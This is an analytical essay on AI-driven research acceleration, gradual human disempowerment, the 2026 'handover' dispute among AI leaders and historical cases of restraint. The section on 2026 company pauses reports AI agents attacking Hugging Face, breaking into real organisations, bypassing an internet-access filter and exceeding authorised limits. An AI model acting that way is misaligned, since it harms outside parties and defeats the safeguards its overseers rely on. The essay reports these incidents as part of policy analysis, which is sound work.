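| Measure | Result | Who supplied it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain that Anthropic's staff report | About 4 times | Anthropic, from a staff survey | People misjudge their own speed |
| Code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times as many lines in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic | More code is not the same as more progress |
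| Choices in AI research where Claude did better than human researchers | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models | Anthropic | A good choice is only one part of a project |
| Share of research compute used for internal AI coding | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI | Shows spending, not results |
| Productivity gain that technical workers report | 1.4 to 2 times | METR, from a survey | An outside body asked, but the answers are still self-reports |

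A randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 gives reason for caution about self-reports. Experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Today's systems are far better, so the trial is weak evidence of their effect, but people may still misjudge it.

Independent evidence is scarcer and more mixed. The AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did not satisfy the original researchers. The strongest outside sign of acceleration is METR's finding about Anthropic, but the company's spending on compute had also risen. Self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue with compute held fixed, so a faster pace that comes from more chips does not demonstrate it.

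The loop could weaken in several ways. One is a shortage of compute, since research ideas need testing and some improvements only pay off in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals the smaller of algorithmic quality and compute, multiplied by compute. With compute fixed at 10, improving the algorithms from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but improving them further, to 1,000, adds nothing. But they note that developers may have found methods suited to huge models only because they kept getting more chips, and might find other methods if the supply stopped.

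AI may also be good at only some of the work. If a training process has two steps, and AI cuts the resources needed for one of them a hundredfold, the other soon accounts for most of the total. Growth would then spurt and fade. AI systems seem to improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster, and more slowly at choosing which problem is worth studying. Progress could therefore be rapid in programming and mathematics but ordinary in medicine or management. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term, though a narrow system might discover a method that helps with everything else.

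Forecasters disagree widely. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines chips with better algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its successor unaided by the end of 2028. These forecasts concern different events, and even a system that could build its successor might not sustain an acceleration.

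### What a break would look like

The clearest sign of a break would be faster progress at a company whose compute and research staff had stopped growing. Outsiders would have difficulty seeing this, because all the leading companies keep adding both and publish almost nothing about how much compute AI systems use for research. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish those figures, and suggest an experiment in which a company randomly varies how much labour and compute each team gets. If extra AI labour achieved little without extra compute, that would count against a break.

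A single jump in speed would not be enough. A useful new tool might raise a in the equation at the start of this section but leave b at zero. Progress would then be faster but still exponential. If b were positive, each doubling would take less time than the last, say 12 months, then eight, then five. If the pace rose once and then held steady for several years, the sceptics would have the better explanation.

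Another thing to watch is the gain in research from each new model, if someone measures it in trials and not only in surveys. A gain that rose well past 15% for each ECI point, and stayed there for several models, would be strong evidence that the loop could sustain itself. That evidence would be weaker if the gains came only from problems that a computer can check, and not also from work with no quick test of success, such as deciding what to research. If companies needed more people and more chips for every further point, the loop would be weakening.

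Nordhaus's signs, productivity growth that keeps rising and a growing share of income for capital, apply to the wider economy. Their absence would be good evidence that the economy is not already being transformed, but for a few years it would be poor evidence about progress in AI laboratories. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption is slow, AI research could accelerate sharply while most executives still reported no change.

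## Whether people would still decide if the machines obeyed

Slow adoption would give people time to adjust, but it would not guarantee that they stay in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence over the future through ordinary commercial and political choices, even without a sudden jump in AI's abilities and even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

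### Why institutions serve people

People steer the economy on purpose when they strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think more of their influence comes from the economy being unable to run without them. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because they want wages, whether or not they care about the person drinking it, and that person can usually afford it because somebody pays for their work too. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour.

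Governments also need people, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs someone to staff the secret police. Ideas and customs have needed human minds to carry them, so a custom that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them.

AI could fill all of these roles. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work. If AI could do almost all mental work, people would have much less to move on to. Companies would feel pressure to use it, because managers who check every decision are slower than a rival's AI. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, while a person needs years of training, and governments tax and regulate human labour far more heavily than AI. Workers who expect AI to replace a skill also have less reason to learn it, which makes replacement more likely.

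Culture may already offer a small example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models will take on the same persona after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, but the persona now spreads partly through machines.

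In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay of his personal views, Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, describes where the economic pressure could lead. He imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, invest the money and run the factories, all better than competitors whose staff use AI as a helper. If human involvement only slows the company down, its owners have a strong reason to stop interfering. The machines still obey, but their instructions amount to earning as much as possible. If most companies did the same, the market might come to serve machines' demands at least as much as people's, without anyone having chosen this.

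Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one institution to correct another, as people normally would, moves the problem elsewhere. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens who live on the payments have still lost their bargaining power as workers, and the state has gained power over them. The companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and on changing public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Each loss of influence therefore makes the next one harder to prevent.

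The paper distinguishes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be comfortable and even much richer, but their share of influence shrinks. The paper compares this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but little say in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The paper quotes the researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal guess is that there is about a 50% chance humanity gradually gives up control in a way that ends in extinction. The argument supports relative disempowerment much better than extinction, which also requires that nobody with any remaining power acts to prevent it.

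### A state that does not need its citizens

A hypothetical country taxes all income at 30%. At first, workers earn 60 of every 100 units it produces. AI then triples output but halves total wages.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 9 |
| Tax from profits | 12 | 81 |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 10% |

The government collects three times as much revenue as before, but it has much less reason to look after its people. Suppose it neglects schools and hospitals until wages fall by a third. Before AI, this would have cost it 6 of its 30 units of revenue, or a fifth, but now it costs 3 of 90, or about 3%. A general strike would also no longer close the factories, as it once would have.

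Obedient machines would also change the government's control of force. Soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd may refuse, because their relatives may be in it. In Romania in December 1989, the army changed sides and the dictatorship collapsed within days. Obedient drones would not change sides, and AI surveillance could find the organisers before a crowd gathered. Elections might continue, but a government would risk less by ignoring the result.

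The nearest real precedent is the "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar income and needs little tax from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite such states as evidence that governments respond less to people they do not depend on. The evidence is mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it also taxes its people heavily. A 2011 study by the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that growing oil income did not generally make them more autocratic. But every oil state has needed human soldiers and officials, so none shows what would happen to a state that needed neither.

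The example also assumes that AI can replace most workers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the mechanisms in such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls, the state in the example will still need its citizens.

### Whether ownership and votes would be enough

One reply is that people would still own the machines. Shareholders would receive the profits, and a government could give every citizen a share. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this might keep people prosperous but doubt it would keep them influential. They cite the writer Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The decline took generations, and many of the families stayed rich, so the example fits relative disempowerment.

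Owners could grow richer and less important at the same time. Suppose that all investments earn 10% a year, and that human owners spend three percentage points of this on living while AI-run organisations reinvest everything. The owners' wealth grows by 7% a year, so after 25 years they are more than five times as rich. But if the economy has grown by 10% a year, their share of it has halved. This can only happen if the law lets organisations without human owners hold property. Restricting what AI systems may own, as the paper suggests, would therefore help a great deal, at least while governments enforced the restrictions.

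Votes protect people better than shares do because everyone has a vote. But votes still depend on courts, officials and police to act on the result. In the invented country above, machines that take orders from the government may do those jobs.

### Comparative advantage and its limit

Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage, under which people can gain from trading with someone who is better than they are at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can translate 100 pages or check 20 invoices, while a person can translate one page or check one invoice. In the time it takes to check an invoice, the AI could translate five pages but the person could translate only one, so it makes sense for the person to check invoices and the AI to translate.

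The person's work is always worth something in this example, but it may not be worth enough to live on. An hour of it saves one twentieth of an hour of the AI's time. If running the AI costs $200 an hour, an employer could pay the person up to $10. If the price falls to $2, the most an employer would pay is 10 cents. In general, the wage w cannot exceed

c/n

where c is the cost of running the AI for an hour and n is the number of times more work it does in an hour than the person does. If s is the hourly wage a person needs to survive, people can no longer live by this work once c/n is below s. Cheaper computing lowers c and better AI raises n. Competition from data centres for land and energy could also raise s.

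Something similar happened to working horses. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about three million by 1960. Horses could pull carts as well as ever, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. Unlike horses, people can vote and own property, so they might live well even on very low wages if they kept those rights.

The limit does not apply to work that AI cannot do, or that buyers want from a human, as they may with nurses, priests and athletes. Such jobs could keep wages high if enough customers had money. But they would give people less leverage than their work does now, because a government can withstand a strike by workers such as athletes.

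Rising wages also would not prove that people were safe. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by the work of economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. While many tasks still need people, each worker becomes more valuable because AI has made everything else cheap. Later, too many workers compete for the few tasks that remain.

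### Asking the machines to protect human control

AI could also strengthen citizens. The paper proposes AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests and keep up with the AI systems used by the other side. A tenant with such a delegate could contest a lease as well as the landlord's lawyer could defend it. This would work best if ordinary people's delegates were about as good as those of companies and governments, and if the companies that made them did not influence their advice. But a citizen who could no longer follow the delegate's reasoning would have to take its advice on trust.

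A more ambitious idea is to instruct obedient systems to protect human control. Developers could build machine soldiers and officials that refused to help cancel an election, perhaps more reliably than people would. Companies already do something related. In NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, an Anthropic spokesperson says the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. This is the best answer to the problem of the machine army, but it depends on who gives the instructions. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo warns that success in controlling superintelligence would put it at the command of "a tiny handful of people". Most people would then have no part in the decisions, even though humans would still be making them.

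Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep control, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. That is plausible where regulators or insurers require a human check, but less so where nobody requires one and it only takes up time. They also exclude superintelligence from the world they describe, so their answer does not cover machines whose work people could not understand well enough to check.

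### The dispute over "handoverism"

Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone intending it. Critics use the word "handoverism" for a deliberate plan to let AI systems take charge. In November 2026, several leading figures in the industry argued about whether some developers have such a plan.

Ball based his essay on a lecture he gave at Harvard on 22 October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said the industry had largely accepted that AI would take increasing control of companies and governments, because people sensed that this was inevitable, not because they thought it good. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

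Three days later the news site Axios, citing unnamed sources and a company slide, reported that many people inside Anthropic believe humanity should one day surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint of Axios's follow-up article, dates the slide to "several years ago" and quotes its vision of a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The closest match the blogger thezvi could find was a slide from 2023. It did not present Amodei's own words, and thezvi doubts the company had fully approved it. Rivals had reason to encourage the story, since Anthropic had listed its shares the week before. The evidence suggests that some employees hold or held the view, but it doesn't show that the company has adopted it.

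Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that people have always defended autocracy as faster and more decisive than democracy, and that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished governing from doing tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole program. He thinks it is often good for AI to do more of these tasks, though he would limit its role in building new AI and might slow some uses to protect jobs.

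The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* reports this denial alongside two of his earlier remarks. In a February interview with *The New York Times*, he said that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In late 2024, he predicted that AI systems would become leaders and give humans orders. The first remark fits his distinction if it refers to tasks such as medical diagnosis. The second is a prediction, and people can predict things they don't want. Neither remark directly contradicts his denial, but he did not address either one in his reply.

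His distinction works better against a deliberate handover than against a gradual one. A government could give AI tasks such as drafting laws, choosing investments and predicting where riots will start, each for a sensible reason, and later find that its ministers only signed what the systems had prepared. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports his view that governments, companies and individuals should share the choice of where AI may act alone, rather than leave it to a single decision-maker. But dividing the choice this way could lead to gradual disempowerment, since nobody would be responsible for the combined effect.

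Altman has taken a firmer public line, writing in early November that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress", according to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026). In September he had told the United Nations Security Council that nobody should train a system without a strong case that it would stay under human control. He says in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that companies must allow for competitive pressure and for both accidental and intentional transfers of control. This is closer to the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe. OpenAI's proposal to limit AI's capability relative to people follows from this position.

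Amodei dismisses much of this talk as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" from companies whose products are no different from his own. His criticism is fair, because both companies sell AI that does whole tasks without a person, and both kept releasing more advanced models after calling for restraint. But the same criticism applies to Anthropic, which said in its share filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September.

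Researchers at the two companies also reject a handover, according to thezvi. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, disavows the consensus that Ball described. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI. For this to work, aligned systems would have to remain more capable than misaligned ones and use that lead to keep the misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Barak says the industry is not on course to achieve this. His approach would need a cap on the speed of progress, and he knows of no good way to set one.

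The blogger thezvi concludes from such answers that "The Plan is No Plan". In thezvi's view, most companies know that a handover is unwanted, have nothing better to offer, and talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that someone, perhaps a wiser AI, will work out the rest. This accusation is different from the one in Axios, and more convincing. The companies have published proposals for slowing down, but not a detailed account of how people would govern alongside superintelligence. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no one had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

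Ball has at least suggested some measures, but the only detailed account of them comes from a hostile opinion piece in a student magazine, The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*. It says he would avoid building the most troublesome kinds of AI, restrict knowledge of the technology to a trusted few, and perhaps nationalise the industry. If that account is fair, his measures might keep humans in control but also create the concentration of power that Kokotajlo fears.

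### Measuring who decides

To keep a say, most people would need an income that did not depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the AI. Soldiers and officials, whether human or machine, would have to refuse unlawful orders. People would have to be able to overrule AI systems without causing a disaster, so some people would need to keep the skills to do the work themselves. Competing companies and countries would have to accept similar limits, or those that kept people in charge would fall behind.

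Some of this can be measured now. Statisticians track the share of output that goes to workers, and a long fall would be a warning. A steady share would be weaker evidence of safety, because wages might hold up until shortly before they collapsed. Kulveit and colleagues also want figures for AI's share of the economy, the money AI systems spend without supervision, and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. National accounts record none of these separately. According to thezvi, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, wants companies to tell the government how much of their AI development they have automated.

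Counting automated tasks would not show who is in charge. A manager who approves 99% of an AI system's recommendations may have checked them all or read none. An organisation could find out by planting bad recommendations among the real ones and counting how many its staff reject. It could also switch the system off for a day and see whether anyone can do the work.

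## The view that it cannot be refused, and the historical record

Some writers conclude that nobody can refuse the singularity, however much people might want to, because companies and countries that keep people in charge may fall behind. This is a claim about what people can do, so past attempts to stop or delay a technology are evidence for or against it.

### Why prohibition was supposed to fail

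An early version of the argument comes from von Neumann, in *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay of 1955. For two centuries, he wrote, industrial countries had absorbed the strains of new technology by spreading over more territory, but now they were running out of room. Weapons, and before long control of the climate, would affect the whole earth at once. The first remedy he considered was to ban the most dangerous technologies. He called this a "pseudosolution" and gave four reasons:

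1. The parts of science and technology are so intertwined that, in the long run, people could stop one only by stopping them all.
2. Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs".
3. Anyone who broke a ban could gain a military advantage, so somebody would have to enforce it worldwide. An authority able to do that could exist only if countries had already settled their quarrels.
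4. Prohibition goes against the whole spirit of the industrial age. People would accept it only after the disasters they feared had happened, and even two world wars had not disillusioned them enough.

Von Neumann thought the fourth reason was the most important. Later history gives it mixed support. Most rich countries now require companies to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, a large restraint on a profitable industry. But many governments passed those laws only after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of babies.

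Von Neumann judged from experience with military secrets that governments could keep secret science apart from open science for perhaps five years, and that any line between useful and harmful subjects would vanish within about ten. This should discourage anyone who wants to stop superintelligence for ever, but Amodei hopes to gain only a year or two. Although von Neumann wrote that "for progress there is no cure", he did not think people were helpless. He recommended "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", which is closer to pacing than to giving up.

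Two of von Neumann's examples turned out differently from what he expected. He thought nuclear power might make energy free within a few decades, but cost, regulation and public fear have held it back in many countries. He also wrote that governments would exploit control of the climate once they had it. The United States did seed clouds over Vietnam from 1967 to 1972 to wash out enemy supply routes, but in 1977 countries began to sign a convention against hostile weather modification. No government is deliberately cooling the planet today, although spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would probably cost only billions of dollars a year. Cooling the planet is the better counterexample so far, because rain-making was a feeble weapon and therefore easy to give up.

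### Competition and completion

In 1993 Vinge argued from competition alone. He wrote that every advance in automation brings such a large advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", that banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it".

Vinge's argument assumes that if some groups refuse to build a superintelligence, another will build it. If every government were afraid and enforced a ban, only groups that could escape all of them could continue the work, and it isn't obvious that they could afford it. Vinge also assumes that whoever builds it first will benefit. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) points out that nobody feels economic pressure to build a machine that harms its owner more than it helps. She argues that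 if an unaligned superintelligence would probably destroy the world, there is no more incentive to build it than any other useless machine, though people might still build one by mistake. Much then depends on what the people in charge believe. A government that expects to control a superintelligence will feel the competitive pressure Vinge describes, whether or not that expectation is correct.

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) made a more general claim, which he called the technological completion conjecture. He argued that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasoned that neglected routes get easier as general knowledge and instruments improve, until "even a tiny effort" is enough. In his view, funding decisions can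 change the order in which capabilities arrive but not the final list.

Bostrom mentions two ways the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be too hard to develop even with unlimited time, or people might be able to develop one but never do so, while the rest of science carried on. Advocates of permanent refusal propose the second, so quoting the conjecture against them only restates the disagreement. The conjecture also gives no date, so a delay of 300 years would be consistent with it. So would any historical case of restraint, since a defender can always say that the technology will come later. Bostrom himself says that obtaining a capability does not mean using it.

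The political scientist Allan Dafoe describes how competition could produce such a result without anyone wanting it, through a mechanism he calls military–economic adaptationism. Societies that adopt more powerful technologies win wars or grow richer, and the rest copy them, fall under their control or lose influence. Eventually the world consists mostly of adopters, through a process similar to natural selection. Dafoe limits the claim to large scales, since culture and politics may decide which technologies people use over short periods or within one country.

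How much time this leaves depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose two countries have equally large economies, and one accepts a technology that raises its growth from 2% to 3% a year while the other refuses it and continues to grow at 2%. The first country's economy would take about 70 years to become twice as large as the second's. If the technology raised growth to 12%, it would take less than eight. A society can therefore refuse a modestly useful technology for generations and still be able to change its mind, but it could not wait that long with a technology that transformed the economy.

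### The range of cases

Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists dozens of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, with about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. AI is also on the list, because in the early 1990s the American military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

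Technologies have gone unused for very different reasons. For centuries, English investors avoided mechanical sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Weavers worked for five thousand years before someone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. Nobody had decided against the shuttle, so its delay doesn't show restraint. A fair test of whether people can refuse a technology needs cases in which they saw it coming, had some reason to want it, and held back.

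### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

The most famous case is also one of the most doubtful. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon improved on them. In *Giving Up the Gun*, as summarised by Kirkus Reviews (1979), Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued that the gun had beaten the sword by 1575, but that after 1637 the Japanese turned away from guns for more than 200 years. Perrin held that they had noticed that better weapons killed more people faster and "diminished human stature". Europeans had noticed this too, but their backlash came to nothing.

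According to Enomoto, most English-language accounts of the subject rely heavily on Perrin, whereas Japanese historians have severely criticised his argument or dismissed it. Farmers kept large numbers of guns to shoot or scare off boar and deer, and the regional lords kept them in their armouries, but the rapid improvement of guns for war stopped. The Tokugawa shoguns, who had unified the country by force, controlled the main gunsmiths and wanted no new challengers. They also faced no serious enemy at home or abroad, so they had little reason to pay for better weapons.

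Japan's isolation and peace ended quickly after American warships arrived in 1853. Japanese lords bought modern rifles, and within 15 years they were fighting a civil war with them. Maas's list includes a 250-year firearms ban, which overstates what happened. The history fits Dafoe's mechanism rather well, because military competition hardly affected Japan while it was isolated and at peace, and then returned suddenly.

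### Weapons that governments gave up

Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, tried to hold back the atomic bomb before it was built. In 1939 he asked other physicists not to publish their results on nuclear fission, in case German scientists used them. A French team published anyway. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, cites an earlier study by Grace, which concluded that Szilard had "at best limited or ambiguous success". But his efforts made physicists more aware of what their work could lead to, and probably helped prepare the way for the stricter secrecy that followed.

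In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would control all uranium and every dangerous nuclear activity. According to Hatz, the plan failed because of the early Cold War, excessive secrecy, domestic politics and worries about sovereignty, and because Soviet leaders saw it as a way to make American dominance permanent.

Most countries that have started or considered a nuclear weapons programme gave it up. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay counts between 31 and 38 such programmes, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Sweden, for example, a neutral country close to the Soviet Union, had the scientists and uranium for a bomb and worked on one for about two decades. But its governing party was divided, the army and navy worried about their own budgets, and many officials expected the United States to protect the country in practice.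 Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and closed the programme down.

South Africa went further and destroyed the six nuclear bombs it had built. President F. W. de Klerk gave the order soon after he took office in 1989. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and the government wanted to end its isolation. Some historians add that it did not want to leave bombs to a government led by Nelson Mandela's party. South Africa has not built nuclear weapons since.

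These decisions contradict the idea that a state takes every powerful weapon it can get. Some were not entirely free choices, since Taiwan and South Korea stopped largely because of American pressure. The decisions are also limited evidence that humanity could refuse a technology altogether. When Sweden declined to build nuclear weapons, other countries already had them, and thousands remained in the world. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be a catastrophe, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, thirty countries' refusal to build one would not help much.

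Biological weapons have come closer to being refused by everyone. President Richard Nixon renounced them for the United States in November 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them worldwide, opened for signature in 1972. American officials saw little military use for them because germs act slowly and can infect the side that releases them, and because the country already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. Officials also feared that research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

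The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff, partly because some Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating too. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed infected meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992.

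In this case, as Vinge predicted, one side stopped and the other went ahead. Yet the United States did not restart its programme and suffered no measurable loss, because the Soviet Union never found a way to turn its lead into power. A secret lead in AI would probably be worth much more, since its owner could use it every day without starting a war.

### Biologists who held back

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut pieces of DNA from one organism and join them to the DNA of another. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he dropped the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins,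 and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses.

As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied with the moratorium. In February 1975, seven months after it began, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with rules. The rules matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment and still prohibited the most dangerous ones. Biologists also bred weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. In 1978 Genentech used bacteria to make human insulin. Over the following years the American authorities relaxed most of the rules because the feared accidents had not happened.

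Restraint on human cloning has lasted far longer. In 1996 Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. She was the only live birth from 277 attempts. Many countries soon banned the cloning of babies, and others, including the United States, restricted funding for it. No binding world treaty bans it. A company founded by a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have cloned a girl but never offered proof, and nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person since.

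People went on cloning animals, though, and in 2018 Chinese scientists announced two cloned monkeys. The ability to clone a human is therefore probably within reach, but people have refused to use it. Bostrom's conjecture allows for people to develop an ability and refuse some of its uses. With superintelligence, the ability would be harder to separate from its use, since a system that had escaped its makers' control would act without permission.

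Also in 2018, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists, in China and abroad, condemned him almost at once. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such work a specific crime. Grace argues that human genetic modification shows countries can hold back from a technology without coordinating, even when it might make them more competitive. Her example has weakened a little since she wrote. In 2025 at least two American start-ups announced plans to research embryo editing, though neither has announced a birth from an edited embryo.

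The newest biological case is mirror life. The molecules of living things are left- or right-handed, like gloves, and every known organism uses the same version. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, and a few biologists had hoped to build a whole mirror-image bacterium. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against doing so in the journal *Science*. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants almost unopposed. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not control it.

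Some of those who signed had been working towards mirror cells, and they stopped. The signatories asked funders not to support efforts to create such cells but defended work on individual mirror molecules, which might be used in long-lasting drugs. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so nobody has yet had to refuse to build one when it was possible. The case is encouraging mainly because the warning came early. By contrast, Berg's colleagues wrote when the experiments were already possible, and He Jiankui's critics learned of his work after the twins were born.

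### The company pauses of 2026

There are also recent cases from AI companies. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face" (Axios, August 2026). OpenAI wrote in "Path to Astra" (September 2026) that it had kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting that run.

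Anthropic had a similar reason to stop. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In "Improving our alignment and security efforts", Anthropic (August 2026) said that it had halted outside evaluations of hacking and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day. ETV Bharat (September 2026) reported in "Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns" that Meta had also held back a model, although Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

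OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. Press Trust of India reported that the company stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models ("OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs", September 2026). The Associated Press connected the pause to incidents over the summer ("OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...", September 2026). OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

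OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, Reuters reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026). GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale. In November, Mynavi News reported that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

So companies in fierce competition can stop even when their rivals do not, and OpenAI did, although it says it lost ground. But most of these pauses lasted weeks, and the companies kept selling the models they already had. They resemble an airline grounding one type of aircraft after an accident until engineers find the fault. The companies were also protecting themselves, because a model that breaks into other people's computers is a legal and commercial danger to its owner. None of the pauses tested whether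 a company would give up a model that worked as intended and could be sold.

### What made restraint possible

Five conditions recur in these cases. The table compares the cases with the development of frontier AI worldwide, but leaves out gene-edited babies, which resemble cloning.

| Case | Weak demand | Single owner | Visible facilities | Public disgust | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
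| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | Yes, during the long peace | Largely | Partly | No | Older guns and swords |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | No | No | No | Some fear | Weakened bacteria |
| Abandoned nuclear programmes | Often | Yes, within each country | Yes | In some countries | Protection by an ally |
| American biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Nuclear weapons |
| Human reproductive cloning | Yes | No | No | Yes | Fertility treatment |
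| Mirror bacteria | Yes, so far | No | No | Few people have heard of them | Mirror molecules |
| Company pauses, 2026 | No | Yes, within each company | No | No | Existing models |
| Frontier AI worldwide | No | No | Partly | Some, and divided | Existing or specialised models |

Restraint has lasted longest where demand was weak. Cloning, biological weapons in the United States and nuclear weapons in Sweden all offered little that people could not get another way, and the restraint has held for decades. Where demand was strong, as with recombinant DNA and the AI companies' own models, people stopped for weeks or months and then continued under new rules. A single owner can stop easily but can also start again easily, because the owner can change its mind.

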